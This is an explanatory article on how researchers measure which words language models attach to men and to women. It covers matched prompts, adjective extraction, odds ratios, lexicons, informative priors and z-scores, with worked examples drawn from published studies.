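# Words that language models attach to men and to women, and how odds ratios measure them

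## What does it mean for a word to be tied to men or to women in a model's text?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write letters, stories and biographies, and their wording varies somewhat with the gender of the person they write about. Researchers measure this difference by generating many texts about women and many about men, then comparing the word counts. Most of this work looks at adjectives and at words for traits such as leadership or warmth.

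Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) give a typical example in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*. They asked ChatGPT for a reference letter for Kelly, a 22-year-old female student at UCLA, and another for Joseph, a 22-year-old male student there. A paragraph from Kelly's letter praises her interpersonal skills (twice) and her teamwork, and calls her a "well-liked member" of the academic community. The paragraph from Joseph's letter mentions leadership skills and uses the phrases "natural leader" and "role model". Requests that are identical except for the gender they state are called matched prompts, though in this pair the first name also changes, as a second signal of gender.

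Social scientists call the two kinds of praise agentic and communal. Agentic words describe acting, leading and asserting oneself, such as by speaking up, influencing others or starting things. Communal words describe caring, helping and getting along, which includes accepting other people's direction. Kelly's paragraph uses more communal words, and Joseph's uses more agentic ones.

One pair of letters is weak evidence, though. Joseph's paragraph also mentions volunteering and working in diverse teams, and Kelly's opens with her exceptional academic performance. A second request for Kelly's letter would produce a different letter, perhaps with "leader" in it. The definition therefore has to rest on many texts. A word leans male when it occurs at a higher rate in texts about men than in texts about women, and it leans female when the reverse is true. The usual measure is the odds ratio, which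 is the odds of the word in texts about men divided by its odds in texts about women. A ratio above 1 means the word leans male, and a ratio below 1 means it leans female.

The differences can be far too small to see in any single text. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) analysed 62,873 bedtime stories from 16 models, with requests that differed only in whether the listening child was a daughter or a son. Agentic words made up 34.9 of every 1,000 tokens (roughly, words) in the stories for sons and 32.1 in those for daughters, while communal words made up 46.0 and 49.3. In a story of 150 words, the agentic gap comes to less than half a word. Both kinds of word appeared in more than 98% of the stories for either child. For one of the models, GPT-4.1, the agentic gap changed direction across five repeats of the experiment, while the communal gap kept the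 same direction. The study varied only the listener's gender, and the counted words could describe any character in the story.

The text a language model produces depends partly on chance. The model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in some text and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A tendency to use a word more for men or for women is therefore a difference in probabilities, and estimating it takes many draws.

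Developers set those probabilities in two stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict large amounts of text, much of it from the web. Post-training then adjusts the model with example answers, preferences and rewards, so that it behaves like an assistant. Either stage can change the word rates. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, attributes skewed portrayals of social groups partly to pretraining text, including subtly biased wording as well as open abuse. It adds that post-training can reduce a model's portrayal of a group to a single type.

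### Who appears, and in what words

Representation is how often women and men appear in a model's text, and description is the words used about them. Either can change without the other. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) had three models write personas and biographies for 63 occupations without stating a gender. On average women outnumbered men, even in occupations where most real workers are men, but the words used about them still differed. For GPT-4o-mini's engineers, the words that distinguished women included "empowered" and "young", while those that distinguished men included "startup" and "technical".

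How often a model writes about women or men depends on the task. Spillner (2024), in *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories*, found that 66% of the characters were female in 2,102 ChatGPT stories about people in various professions, with equal numbers of prompts for stereotypically male and stereotypically female professions. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six models continue a story about a talking animal. Of the 23,800 stories, 2.2% had feminine characters and 40.6% had masculine ones. In most of the rest, the animal was "it" or had no pronoun. Counting women therefore reveals little about how a model describes them, and a measure of description has to correct for one gender possibly appearing more often.

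Nearly all of this research compares only two genders, mostly for practical reasons. Singular "they" is hard for software to distinguish from plural "they", ready-made prompt templates offer only male and female terms, and non-binary people seldom appear unless the prompt specifies them. Mickel and colleagues did track non-binary characters, but dropped them from the word comparison because they made up less than 10% of the outputs. As a result, the literature provides little evidence about which words models attach to non-binary people. An odds ratio compares two groups, so it would not show which words marked a third.

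### Measured first in human writing

Researchers found this pattern in human writing before anyone looked for it in large language models. *It's a Man's Wikipedia?* (2015) found that Wikipedia articles about women disproportionately discuss marriage and divorce. *First Women, Second Sex* (2015), also a study of Wikipedia, found more sex-related content in women's biographies and more prominent cognition-related content in men's.

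Fast, Vachovsky and Bernstein (2016) studied the question in fiction, on a much larger scale, in *Shirtless and Dangerous*. They used 1.8 billion words from about 600,000 stories on Wattpad, a site where amateurs publish their writing (fan fiction is the largest of its twenty genres). A parser matched verbs and adjectives to their male or female subjects. From "she ruined him" it extracts "ruined" with a female subject, and from "he was deranged" it extracts "deranged" with a male one. This gave them 42 million actions and 4.3 million adjectives. Male pronouns were 1.24 times as common as female ones, so they divided the counts by how often each gender appeared, to keep a word from seeming tied to men only because men were mentioned more often.

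Crowd workers then sorted the 2,000 most common verbs and adjectives into sixteen stereotype categories, such as "dominant" or "childish". A word went into a category if at least two of its three raters thought it was related. Each category is a lexicon, a fixed list of words that stand for one trait and are counted together. Strictly speaking, the study's odds ratios are ratios between average rates.

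"Cocky" described male characters at 7.1 times the rate for female ones. Whole categories leaned much less:

| Leans male | Ratio, men to women | Leans female | Ratio, women to men |
|---|---|---|---|
| strong | 2.02 | weak | 1.73 |
| arrogant | 1.30 | submissive | 1.66 |
| sexual | 1.22 | childish | 1.54 |
| violent | 1.10 | dependent | 1.43 |
| angry | 1.05 | emotional | 1.03 |

The right-hand ratios put women's odds in the numerator. The usual definition puts men's odds there, which would turn the 1.73 for "weak" into 0.58. The differences of 3% and 5% in the bottom row are somewhat doubtful evidence of stereotypes, because they are close to no lean at all and pass a significance test only because the sample is enormous. The "beautiful" category unexpectedly leaned very slightly male (1.06), even though the word "beautiful" itself leaned female, because the category also included words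 like "dreamy" and "hot" that writers used more for men.

Male and female authors associated nearly the same words with male and female characters. Across the common verbs and adjectives, the odds ratios from the two sets of authors correlated at 0.98, and 94% of the words leaned toward the same gender in both sets. A model's training text of this kind would therefore contain nearly the same associations whether men or women wrote it.

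Sun and Peng (2021) applied the odds ratio to events instead of adjectives in *Men Are Elected, Women Are Married*, a study of Wikipedia pages on 10,412 celebrities in eight occupations. They used a program to detect event words (usually verbs) and ranked the events by odds ratio, separately for the "Career" and "Personal Life" sections. In the career sections of writers' pages, the most female-leaning events included divorce, marriage and wedding, while the most male-leaning included election and protest. They also give the example of the actors Loretta Young and Grant Withers, whose 1930 elopement appeared under "Career" on her page and under "Personal Life" on his.

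If the detector was better at spotting weddings in sentences about women, that alone would have produced the result. Sun and Peng checked for this by putting 50 female and 50 male names into the same sentences. The detector did about equally well on both, and they corrected the counts for the events where it did not. They also confirmed that the listed events were common, so the ranking did not depend on a few rare words. The theme is clearest for writers and actors. For chefs, the career lists are hard to read as a stereotype ("hire", "debut" and "sign" for women, "include", "focus" and "explore" for men).

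### The first audits of models

OpenAI's GPT-3 was a pretrained model without the post-training that later chatbots received. The paper that introduced it, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), included a short test of its descriptive words. The researchers had the model continue openings such as "He was very" and "She would be described as", 800 times each, and looked for adjectives and adverbs that followed one gender at a higher rate than the other. The female list included "beautiful" (158 times), "gorgeous" (28), "bubbly" and "petite". The male list was more mixed and included "personable" (22), "large" (16), "lazy" (14) and "eccentric" (13).

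The result for "beautiful" is hard to dismiss. The evidence for many of the other words is weak, because most of the listed words occurred fewer than 20 times, and entries like "mostly" and "survive" look more like noise than an association with men. The published table also gives each word's count for only one gender, so readers cannot calculate an odds ratio from it. Brown and colleagues wrote that models tend to reflect the stereotypes in their training data, but this test counted words only in the model's output and did not compare them with the training text. It therefore cannot show whether the model repeats an association at the same strength or amplifies it.

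Two years later, Microsoft and NVIDIA repeated the exercise on Megatron-Turing NLG, a model three times the size of GPT-3 that they had deliberately trained without any countermeasure against bias. In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) used more varied openings, such as "The father was known for" and "The daughter was regarded as", and again generated 800 continuations of each. They kept only the first sentence of each continuation, because the later text usually drifted to unrelated events, and then listed the 100 most frequent adjectives for each gender.

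Almost 80 of the 100 adjectives were the same for women and men. Of the words distinctive to women, "beautiful" ranked highest, as their second most frequent adjective, with "attractive", "sweet" and "slim" further down. The men's distinctive words began only at rank 51 and included "violent", "eccentric" and "aggressive". Smith and colleagues found the overlap encouraging, and it is a useful corrective to lists that show only the extremes. But overlap is a weak test, because a word at rank 3 for women and rank 90 for men counts as shared, however different its rates. The bedtime stories would pass the same sort of test, because nearly every one contains both kinds of word.

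In *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories*, Lucy and Bamman (2021) studied whole stories rather than sentence fragments. They had GPT-3 continue single sentences about 2,154 characters from 402 contemporary novels, choosing sentences with no gendered pronoun, and compared the results with the novels' own continuations. Masculine characters outnumbered feminine ones in both. Stories with a feminine main character had more about family, emotions and the body, while stories with a masculine main character had more about politics, war and sports. The topic differences in GPT-3's stories correlated strongly with those in the books (0.84).

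Lucy and Bamman also compared 7,334 paired stories, in which the same opening sentence led GPT-3 to use "she" in one run and "he" in another. The topic differences were smaller than across all the stories but followed the same pattern. For family, the gap was 0.7 percentage points of a story's topic mix, down from 1.4.

They also scored the verbs and adjectives attached to each character by how close their meanings were to lists of words for appearance, intellect and power, several of them borrowed from Fast and colleagues. In the paired stories, feminine characters still scored higher on appearance and lower on power. The power gap remained even when the opening sentence gave the character a powerful verb. On intellect, the paired stories showed no significant difference, and across all stories feminine characters scored highest. A later comparison, *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024),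 found weaker associations with intellect for female protagonists in stories by both GPT-3.5 and human writers, so the finding on intellect looks less settled than those on appearance and power.

Lucy and Bamman concluded that GPT-3 had internally linked gender to appearance and power. The pairs support an association but don't show its direction. GPT-3 produced the pronoun and the plot together, so a story already heading towards a battlefield may have made "he" more likely, rather than the reverse. Prompts that state the gender from the start remove this problem. Wan and colleagues used such prompts to generate their reference letters, and adopted Sun and Peng's odds ratio to compare the nouns and adjectives in them.

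## How do researchers get from a prompt to a word's odds ratio?

Several later studies took their odds ratio from the procedure that Wan and colleagues used for reference letters. The researcher writes matched prompts, generates many texts, extracts the adjectives, counts them separately for each gender, computes a ratio for every adjective and sorts the adjectives by ratio. Most of the decisions that can change the result come before the calculation, in wording the prompts and choosing which words to count.

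### Writing the prompts

The simplest prompts state the gender and nothing else about the person. In *SPAGBias*, Su, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 for stories of up to 30 words about "a man" or "a woman" in each of 62 urban places, such as a kitchen, a garage or a bus stop.

Other researchers add a name to the prompt. Huang (2024), in *Unveiling Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 for student evaluations of the university teachers "Mary Woods" and "John Woods", and also stated each teacher's gender. Names make a request more realistic, but they carry information besides gender. Huang points out that Woods is a mostly white surname, and a first name can also suggest age or class. With only one name for each gender, researchers cannot separate the effect of gender from the effect of the particular name. The Kelly and Joseph letters have the same problem. Using many names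 for each gender would average out most of the differences between individual names.

A more elaborate method swaps the gender in a biography. Wan and colleagues did this in their main experiment, which simulates a user who pastes in some facts about the candidate. They picked two random paragraphs from each of the Wikipedia biographies that Sun and Peng had collected. They then made male and female versions by changing the pronouns and substituting a random surname and a random first name of the right gender. This gave them 3,014 biographies of men and 3,014 of women. Both genders have the same careers in this set, so careers cannot explain a difference in the letters.

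The swap can leave traces of the original person, though. One letter describes an actor named Christoph Walters who received an Oscar nomination for playing "Shug Walters" in *The Color Purple*. The film's character is a woman named Shug Avery, and the program evidently replaced her surname along with the real performer's. A model that recognises the film might write about Walters as it would about a woman, which would shrink the measured difference.

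The prompt can also specify the gender of the intended reader. In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) asked three models for short messages about energy aimed at men or at women. As with the bedtime stories, the counted words can describe anything in the text, such as solar panels.

### Generating the texts

Huang ran each of 12 prompts (two teachers, six subjects) 30 times, for 360 evaluations. Su and colleagues also generated 30 stories per prompt, for 3,720 stories about a lone man or woman. In a smaller experiment, Wan and colleagues used each prompt once, combining two names, five ages and twelve occupations to produce 120 letters.

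Repeating a prompt gives a better estimate for that prompt, and varying it helps show whether the result depends on the wording. For example, when Su and colleagues asked models whether men or women were more likely to be in a given place, reversing the order of the two options often reversed the answer for neutral places such as bus stops.

Researchers can adjust the amount of randomness with a setting called temperature. At 1, the software draws tokens with the model's own probabilities, and near 0 it almost always takes the most probable one. Wan and colleagues used 1 for ChatGPT but 0.1 for Alpaca, an open model from Stanford. For Alpaca they also set a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to use "warm" twice in the same letter. The two models' word counts are therefore not directly comparable, but researchers can still compare men with women within each model.

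Some outputs are unusable, so Wan and colleagues kept a letter only if it was not empty, had no long unbroken strings and contained the word "recommend". ChatGPT produced a usable letter for all 6,028 biographies, and Alpaca for 70% of them. Two other open models, StableLM and Vicuna, produced usable letters for only 25% and 8%, so the researchers dropped them. Filtering can also unbalance the comparison. If the letter for the female version of a biography passes and the one for the male version fails, the woman's letter has no counterpart in the set unless the researcher removes it too.

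### Extracting the adjectives

A program then labels every word with its part of speech and keeps the adjectives. Wan and colleagues, Huang and Islam all used spaCy, a free Python library. The right label depends on context ("kind" is an adjective in "a kind colleague" and a noun in "one of a kind"), and the program makes mistakes. Wan and colleagues list "multi" and "non" as adjectives, Huang lists "well", and Islam lists an emoji. Such errors matter little if they affect both genders alike, but they take up places in a top-ten list.

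The next step reduces words to their base forms, so that "kind", "kinder" and "kindest" share one count. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) includes this step, also with spaCy. Wan and colleagues do not mention it, and their lists contain "biggest" and "highest", so they probably counted each form separately. Counting forms separately makes each count smaller and noisier. The effect is modest for adjectives, most of which appear in a single form, and larger for verbs. Sun and Peng counted many verbs and reduced them to their base forms, as did Fast and colleagues.

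Some words appear more often for one gender simply because they state it. *Analysing Differences* compared persuasive arguments in which "female" occurred 20 times in the responses for women and once in those for men, while "male" occurred twice for women and 19 times for men. Both adjectives would rank near the ends of a list sorted by odds ratio without revealing a stereotype. Wan and colleagues left such words in, so their most distinctive nouns include "man" and "father" for men and "actress" and "mother" for women.

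Researchers must also decide whether to count every adjective in the text or only those that describe the person. Wan and colleagues counted them all, so the adjectives from the paragraph in Kelly's letter include "academic", which describes her performance and her community. This shortcut is reasonable for a letter about one person, because praise for the candidate's work is also praise for the candidate. It works less well for stories, because an adjective in a story about a woman may describe her brother.

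Fast and colleagues counted only adjectives that their parser matched to a subject or that came right before a gendered noun, as in "the upset mother". This method is fairly precise, but it misses sentences such as "the engineer was brilliant", where nothing nearby gives the engineer's gender.

Coreference resolution software works out which words in a text refer to the same character, such as "the engineer" in one sentence and "she" in the next. Finkley and colleagues used it to assign pronouns in their animal stories. If a farmer asks a bear whether she wants some honey, for example, "she" should count for the bear. They labelled 200 stories by hand to check the software, which had an average F1 score of 0.95 against their labels. F1 takes into account both missed and false cases, and equals 1 for perfect agreement. However, their prompt asked for at most three sentences, and longer stories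 with more characters are probably harder for the software.

A newer option is to have a language model extract the terms. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) prompted a model to list the terms describing the main character in each story, along with verbs for the character's role. This method handles varied phrasing, but the extracting model may have gender associations of its own. It might, for example, miss "gentle" more often when the character is a man.

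Sun and Peng tested their event detector against 10,508 sentences in which they had labelled the events by hand. It caught 87.1% of the events in text about women and 89.8% in text about men. A general gap like this does not distort an odds ratio, because it shrinks a word's count and the counts of all the other words by the same proportion, and the two effects cancel. The ratio is distorted only when the detector misses a particular word more often for one gender than it misses other words, so Sun and Peng made their corrections event by event.

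### The formula

At this point the researcher has two tables of counts, one for the texts about men and one for the texts about women. For an adjective *a*, Wan and colleagues compute:

**OR(a) = [ Eᵐ(a) / Σ Eᵐ(other adjectives) ] ÷ [ Eᶠ(a) / Σ Eᶠ(other adjectives) ]**

- Eᵐ(a) is the number of times the adjective occurs in the texts about men.
- Σ Eᵐ(other adjectives) is the number of occurrences of all the other adjectives in those texts, added together.
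- Eᶠ(a) and Σ Eᶠ(other adjectives) are the same two numbers for the texts about women.

Each bracket is the odds of an event, which is the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. *What are the odds you will read this article?*, an introduction for medical readers, gives the example of a die, where the probability of a six is 1/6 and the odds are 1 to 5. Here the event is that an adjective picked at random from the texts is the one in question.

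Islam works through an invented case, in which "driven" occurs 25 times among 500 adjectives in texts for men and 10 times among 600 in texts for women:

| | "driven" | Other adjectives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| Women | 10 | 590 | 600 |

The odds of "driven" are 25/475 for men, or 1 to 19, and 10/590 for women, or 1 to 59. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 3.11, so the word leans male. The natural logarithm of 3.11, about 1.13, is the log-odds ratio. Swapping the two rows would give an odds ratio of 0.32 and a log-odds ratio of −1.13. The two log-odds ratios differ only in sign, so the leans are equally strong, which is hard to see from 3.11 and 0.32.

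Islam smooths the counts by adding 1 to each cell and reports a result of about 2.47, but the printed formula, (26/476)/(11/591), gives about 2.93.

The ratio of plain frequencies is more intuitive than the odds ratio. "Driven" makes up 5% of the men's adjectives (25/500) and 1.67% of the women's (10/600), so its frequency is 3.0 times as high for men. Medical researchers call this a risk ratio, and *Meaningful Associations Redux* defines it alongside the odds ratio. Strictly, "three times as common in texts about men" describes the frequency ratio.

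The odds ratio equals the frequency ratio multiplied by a correction, which is the share of the women's adjectives that are other words divided by the same share for the men's. For "driven" the correction is 0.983/0.95, or about 1.035, so the two ratios are close. When a word is rare, both shares are nearly 1, and so is the correction. A word with frequencies of 0.3% and 0.1% has a frequency ratio of 3 and an odds ratio of 3.006. At 60% and 20%, the frequency ratio is still 3 but the odds ratio is 6. Most single adjectives are rarer than the 5% in the "driven" example, so the choice between the two measures hardly matters for them.

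An advantage of the odds ratio over the frequency ratio is that it treats the table's rows and columns alike. It can be computed by multiplying diagonally across the table, as (25 × 590)/(475 × 10), so it also measures how strongly a word points to a gender. The odds that an occurrence of "driven" comes from a text for men are 25 to 10, the odds for any other adjective are 475 to 590, and the ratio between them is again 3.11.

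### Sorting the list

Wan and colleagues sort the adjectives from the highest odds ratio to the lowest and report the top ten as most distinctive of men and the bottom ten as most distinctive of women. Su and colleagues also print the counts, which makes their lists unusually easy to check. These are some of their adjectives from stories set in 19 private places:

| Adjective | Count, men | Count, women | Odds ratio |
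|---|---|---|---|
| alone | 16 | 6 | 2.71 |
| desperate | 11 | 5 | 2.22 |
| weary | 54 | 36 | 1.55 |
| warm | 6 | 8 | 0.75 |
| quiet | 14 | 23 | 0.60 |
| soft | 6 | 23 | 0.25 |

All six come from the published top and bottom ten, including "warm", with a difference of only two occurrences. Every sorted list has a top and a bottom, even if the words in it barely differ. "Soft", at 6 against 23, is much better evidence. (How to allow for rare words, and how to put a confidence interval around a ratio, is a subject of its own.)

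Su and colleagues' formula uses counts of the other adjectives as denominators, but the ratios in this table appear to compare the odds that a story contains the word. There were 570 private-place stories about each gender, and (16/554)/(6/564) gives the 2.71 printed for "alone". The two calculations should mostly agree for 30-word stories, but they would differ if the texts about one gender used more adjectives overall, because only the formula corrects for that.

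Many researchers remove some words from the list before they sort it. Huang dropped adjectives with fewer than three mentions. Huang also dropped those with an odds ratio below 0.1 or above 10, reasoning that such extremes usually come from a word that is absent for one gender. But the second rule would also remove a word that occurred 40 times for women and twice for men. Huang then took logarithms, because the ratios for words that lean towards women were squeezed between 0.1 and 1, while those for words that lean towards men spread from 1 to 10.

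Huang sorted each subject's words separately, so each list was based on only 30 evaluations per gender. "Outstanding" was distinctive of men in computer science but of women in engineering, and "active" of men in economics but of women in education. Chance is a simpler explanation for these reversals than subject-specific associations in GPT-4, though such associations are possible. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026), a study of generated children's stories, instead ranks words by a z-score, which divides the log-odds ratio by its estimated uncertainty, so a rare word needs a stronger association with one gender to reach the top.

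### Counting whole lexicons

With few texts, single words appear too rarely to rank reliably. For their 120 simple letters, Wan and colleagues therefore calculated odds ratios for nine lexicons instead of single words: ability, standout, leadership, masculine, feminine, agentic, communal, professional and personal. The formula is the same, but it uses the total count of a lexicon's words in place of one word's count. Islam also used lexicons for a set of 48 messages (eight per gender for each model), but used single nouns and adjectives for a larger set of 1,320.

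Pooling helps because small differences add up. If each of ten communal words occurs three times for men and five times for women, no single word is worth reporting, but the lexicon's totals of 30 and 50 are more informative. Writing the lexicon beforehand also commits researchers to a specific question, such as whether communal words lean female. This matters because people can nearly always find a theme in the words at the ends of a sorted list.

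The results depend on which words are in the list. Wan and colleagues' communal lexicon has twelve entries, including "help", "kind", "warm" and "tact". Some lexicon entries are stems, so that "confiden*" covers both "confident" and "confidence", which would remain separate if words were only reduced to their base forms. The lexicons also overlap heavily. Every agentic entry except "daring" is among the masculine entries too, so a male lean in both lexicons is closer to one finding than to two. A lexicon's total can also hide words that lean in opposite directions, as happened with Fast and colleagues' "beautiful" category.

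The denominator needs more care for lexicons than for single words. Islam divides by the occurrences of words in the other lexicons, leaving out the rest of the text. Each ratio therefore depends on a lexicon's share of the trait words, and a change in one lexicon's count changes the ratios for all the others. Suppose there are only two lexicons and the texts are equally long. Those for men contain 40 agentic and 20 communal words, and those for women contain 20 of each. The communal odds ratio is (20/40)/(20/20), or 0.5, which looks like a strong female lean even though the texts for each gender contain 20 communal words.

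When shares are this large, the odds ratio is also no longer close to the frequency ratio. In the same example, communal words make up a third of the trait words for men and half of those for women. The frequency ratio is 0.67, which is closer to 1 than the odds ratio of 0.5. Lexicon ratios from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same denominator.

### Comparing one group with all the rest

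To study more than two groups, researchers compare each group with all the others combined. Islam did this with four age groups. For the over-65s, the first row of the two-by-two table has the counts from messages for that group, and the second has the combined counts from messages for the other three. Repeating this for each group gives four ratios per lexicon. A ratio above 1 means the group receives more of those words than the others do overall.

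Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, used a similar comparison for seven groups: women, men, nonbinary people, gay men, lesbians, bisexual people and heterosexual people. They gave three models five prompts, such as a request for a story about a character from the group, and collected 50 texts per group. The most frequent words, such as "eyes", "hair", "village" and "town", were nearly the same for every group, but the odds ratios showed differences. For nonbinary characters, the most distinctive words included "gender" and "expectations" from Gemini, "gender", "challenges" and "fluid" from LLaMA, and "community" from GPT-3.5. These lists provide some evidence on nonbinary people, whom comparisons of men with women leave out, though 50 texts is a small sample for measuring the use of single words.

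Ostrow and Lopez use the term "odds ratio" for a frequency ratio, which they define as the probability of a word given the group, divided by its probability across all groups. The denominator includes the group itself, which pulls the result towards 1. If a word has a frequency of 2% in one group and 1% in each of six others of equal size, its frequency ratio is 2.0 against the other six but 1.75 against the whole pool. With seven equal groups, the pooled ratio cannot exceed 7, even for a word that occurs in only one group. The order of the words within a group's list stays nearly the same, so the published lists are still informative, but the sizes of the ratios are not comparable with those from Islam's formula.

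Either version depends on which groups are in the pool. "Kindness" is among GPT-3.5's five most distinctive words for women, for lesbians and for heterosexual people, which is possible because each list compares one group with a mixture of all of them. The groups also overlap, as Ostrow and Lopez acknowledge, since lesbians are women and gay men are men. "Woman" is one of GPT-3.5's top five words for lesbians but not for women. Finding out how a model describes women as opposed to men still requires comparing those two groups directly.

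## When does a high odds ratio mislead?

The highest odds ratios in a list usually belong to rare words, because a few chance occurrences make a big difference to a small count. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, give an example from US Senate speeches about abortion in 1999–2000. The odds of a Republican using "baby" or a related form were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, which fits the way the two parties argued, but the ratio for "April" was even higher, at 7.4.

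### Rare words and zero counts

A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary by chance if the study were repeated. For the log-odds ratio, it is the square root of the summed reciprocals of the four cells in the two-by-two table (the CBU statistics Wiki's *Testing an odds ratio* gives the same sum as the variance, which is the standard error squared). In Islam's invented example, "driven" makes up 25 of 500 adjectives in texts for men and 10 of 600 in texts for women, so the standard error is:

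**√(1/25 + 1/475 + 1/10 + 1/590) ≈ 0.379**

The smallest cell contributes the most to the sum, with the 10 occurrences for women making up about 70% of it here. The 475 and 590 other adjectives add almost nothing, so more text helps only to the extent that it adds occurrences of the word itself.

To get a 95% confidence interval, researchers add and subtract 1.96 standard errors from the log-odds ratio, then convert both ends back to odds ratios, as in *Method to estimate relative risk using exposed proportion and case group data*. The log-odds ratio of "driven" is 1.13, with an interval from 0.39 to 1.88, or about 1.5 to 6.5 as odds ratios. The word probably leans male, but the lean could be slight or very strong.

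Suppose that the same texts contain "gallant" three times for men and never for women. The odds for women are zero, so the ratio is infinite. The usual smoothing adds 0.5 to each cell, which gives (3.5/497.5)/(0.5/600.5), or about 8.45. "Gallant" then ranks far above "driven", but its interval runs from about 0.4 to 164. Three occurrences are compatible with a strong male lean, no lean, or a fairly strong female lean.

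For a word with a zero count, the ratio also depends heavily on the smoothing constant. Adding 1 to each cell instead of 0.5 would give "gallant" a ratio of 4.8, and adding 0.01 would give it 363.

Other simple fixes don't work well either. Monroe and colleagues tried leaving out every word that only one party had used. This removed "infant", which matters in a debate about abortion, and the most Republican words became forms of "perfect", "subsidy" and "percent". Adding 0.5 kept "infant", but most of the top words were still obscure.

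Setting a minimum count removes the worst cases, but the ranking then favours words just above the minimum. Monroe and colleagues suspect this happened in a *Freakonomics* list of baby names ranked by the mothers' average education. A name needed at least ten uses to qualify. The top girls' names were Lucienne, Marie-Claire, Glynnis, Adair and Meira, and each probably had not many more than ten. Huang's rule for teacher evaluations, which dropped adjectives with fewer than three mentions, would have kept "gallant".

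### The informative prior and the z-score

Monroe and colleagues recommend ranking words by a z-score, which is the log-odds ratio divided by its standard error. They also add an informative prior to the counts. The prior consists of expected word counts from a background collection of text, and it works as if the researcher had already seen that many words in each group, with no difference between the groups. With men and women as the groups, the formula is:

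**δ = ln[ (yᵐ + α) / (nᵐ + α₀ − yᵐ − α) ] − ln[ (yᶠ + α) / (nᶠ + α₀ − yᶠ − α) ]**

- yᵐ and yᶠ are the word's counts in the texts about men and about women.
- nᵐ and nᶠ are the total counts of all words (or all adjectives) in those texts.
- α is the word's expected count in the prior, and α₀ is the sum of the expected counts of all words.

Without the prior, δ is the ordinary log-odds ratio. Its variance is again the sum of the reciprocals of four cells, which now include the prior's counts:

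**σ² ≈ 1/(yᵐ + α) + 1/(nᵐ + α₀ − yᵐ − α) + 1/(yᶠ + α) + 1/(nᶠ + α₀ − yᶠ − α)**

The z-score is δ/σ. The second and fourth terms are tiny for most words, and many researchers leave them out.

One common way to build the prior is to pool the texts of both groups. The two groups in the example have 1,100 adjectives between them, including 35 uses of "driven" and 3 of "gallant". The researcher can use these counts as they are, or scale them down or up to make the prior weaker or stronger:

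| Size of the prior (α₀) | "driven", odds ratio | "driven", z | "gallant", odds ratio | "gallant", z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no prior (0.5 added for "gallant") | 3.11 | 2.99 | 8.45 | 1.41 |
| 110 adjectives | 2.53 | 2.77 | 12.87 | 1.34 |
| 1,100 adjectives | 1.43 | 1.80 | 2.13 | 1.07 |
| 11,000 adjectives | 1.05 | 0.68 | 1.11 | 0.41 |

In every row, "gallant" has the higher odds ratio but "driven" has the higher z-score. Dividing by the standard error therefore reverses the order even with no prior. The prior mainly changes the size of the estimates. A z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96 is usually considered significant at the 5% level, and "driven" passes that threshold with a small prior but not with a large one. A weak prior can also leave the odds ratio extreme when a count is zero. With 110 adjectives, the prior adds only 0.3 to the women's count of "gallant", so the ratio rises to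 nearly 13.

Researchers choose priors of very different sizes. In *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026), the formula adds the equivalent of a single word to each group, which prevents division by zero but barely moves the results towards no difference. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), a study of caste and religion in generated stories, pools all its stories and uses the counts unscaled, so the prior is larger than any one group. In *Gendered Conversation in a Social Game-Streaming Platform*, Nakandala, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2016) compared 71 million chat messages sent to male and female streamers on Twitch. They used a much larger prior, taken from the full set of 1.28 billion messages. The words they display still had z-scores with absolute values between 17 and 175, because the groups were so large and differed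 so much.

The source of the prior matters as well as its size. A prior pooled from the same texts adds to each word's count in roughly the same proportion, so it lowers all the z-scores by a similar factor and hardly changes their order. A prior from other texts can change the order. Monroe and colleagues used Senate speeches on all topics, where "the" is about as common as in speeches on abortion but "infant" is much rarer. Relative to the words' own counts, this prior therefore added far more to common function words than to "infant". "The", "you", "not", "of" and "be" dropped out of the Republican top 20, replaced by forms of "alive", "infant", "brutal", "brain" and "necessary". For generated reference letters, a prior from a large collection of letters on many subjects would probably have the same effect.

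The variance formula assumes that the counts in the data are much larger than the prior's. With a large prior, the 1.96 cutoff is therefore only a rule of thumb and tends to miss real differences.

### How common the word is

A ratio of 3 could mean that a word makes up 3% of the adjectives for men and 1% of those for women, or three in a million and one in a million. A reader would notice the first difference over a few letters but never the second. Printing the counts or rates beside the ratio solves this. At the rates for "driven", the word would appear on average once in every 20-adjective letter for a man and once in every three such letters for a woman.

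Ranking words by the difference in their rates instead of the ratio has the opposite fault of favoring common words, because their rates differ most by chance. When Monroe and colleagues ranked words this way, "to" topped the Democratic list and "the" topped the Republican one. Removing function words beforehand wouldn't solve the problem, because it would delete "her", an important word in speeches about abortion, and move up other common words, such as "Senate".

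Z-scores also tend to be higher for common words when the sample is large. Suppose "strong" makes up 10,000 of 200,000 adjectives for men and 9,500 of 200,000 for women. The odds ratio is only 1.06, but z is 3.7, higher than for "driven". A z-score measures how strong the evidence is that a word leans towards either gender at all. Because a model can write a million words overnight, it is easy to collect strong evidence of a trivial lean.

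Mildenberger (2023), in *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests*, therefore advises using significance to decide which words stay on the list and the size of the difference to rank them. Another option is to rank words by the end of the confidence interval nearer to 1, which is 1.5 for "driven" and 1.03 for "strong". This method excludes "gallant" because its interval includes 1.

### Testing thousands of words

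A 5% significance level means that a word with no real association with either gender has a 5% chance of passing the test. If a researcher tests 2,000 such words, about 100 will pass, around 50 for each gender. Chance alone could fill a top-20 list for each gender with "significant" words.

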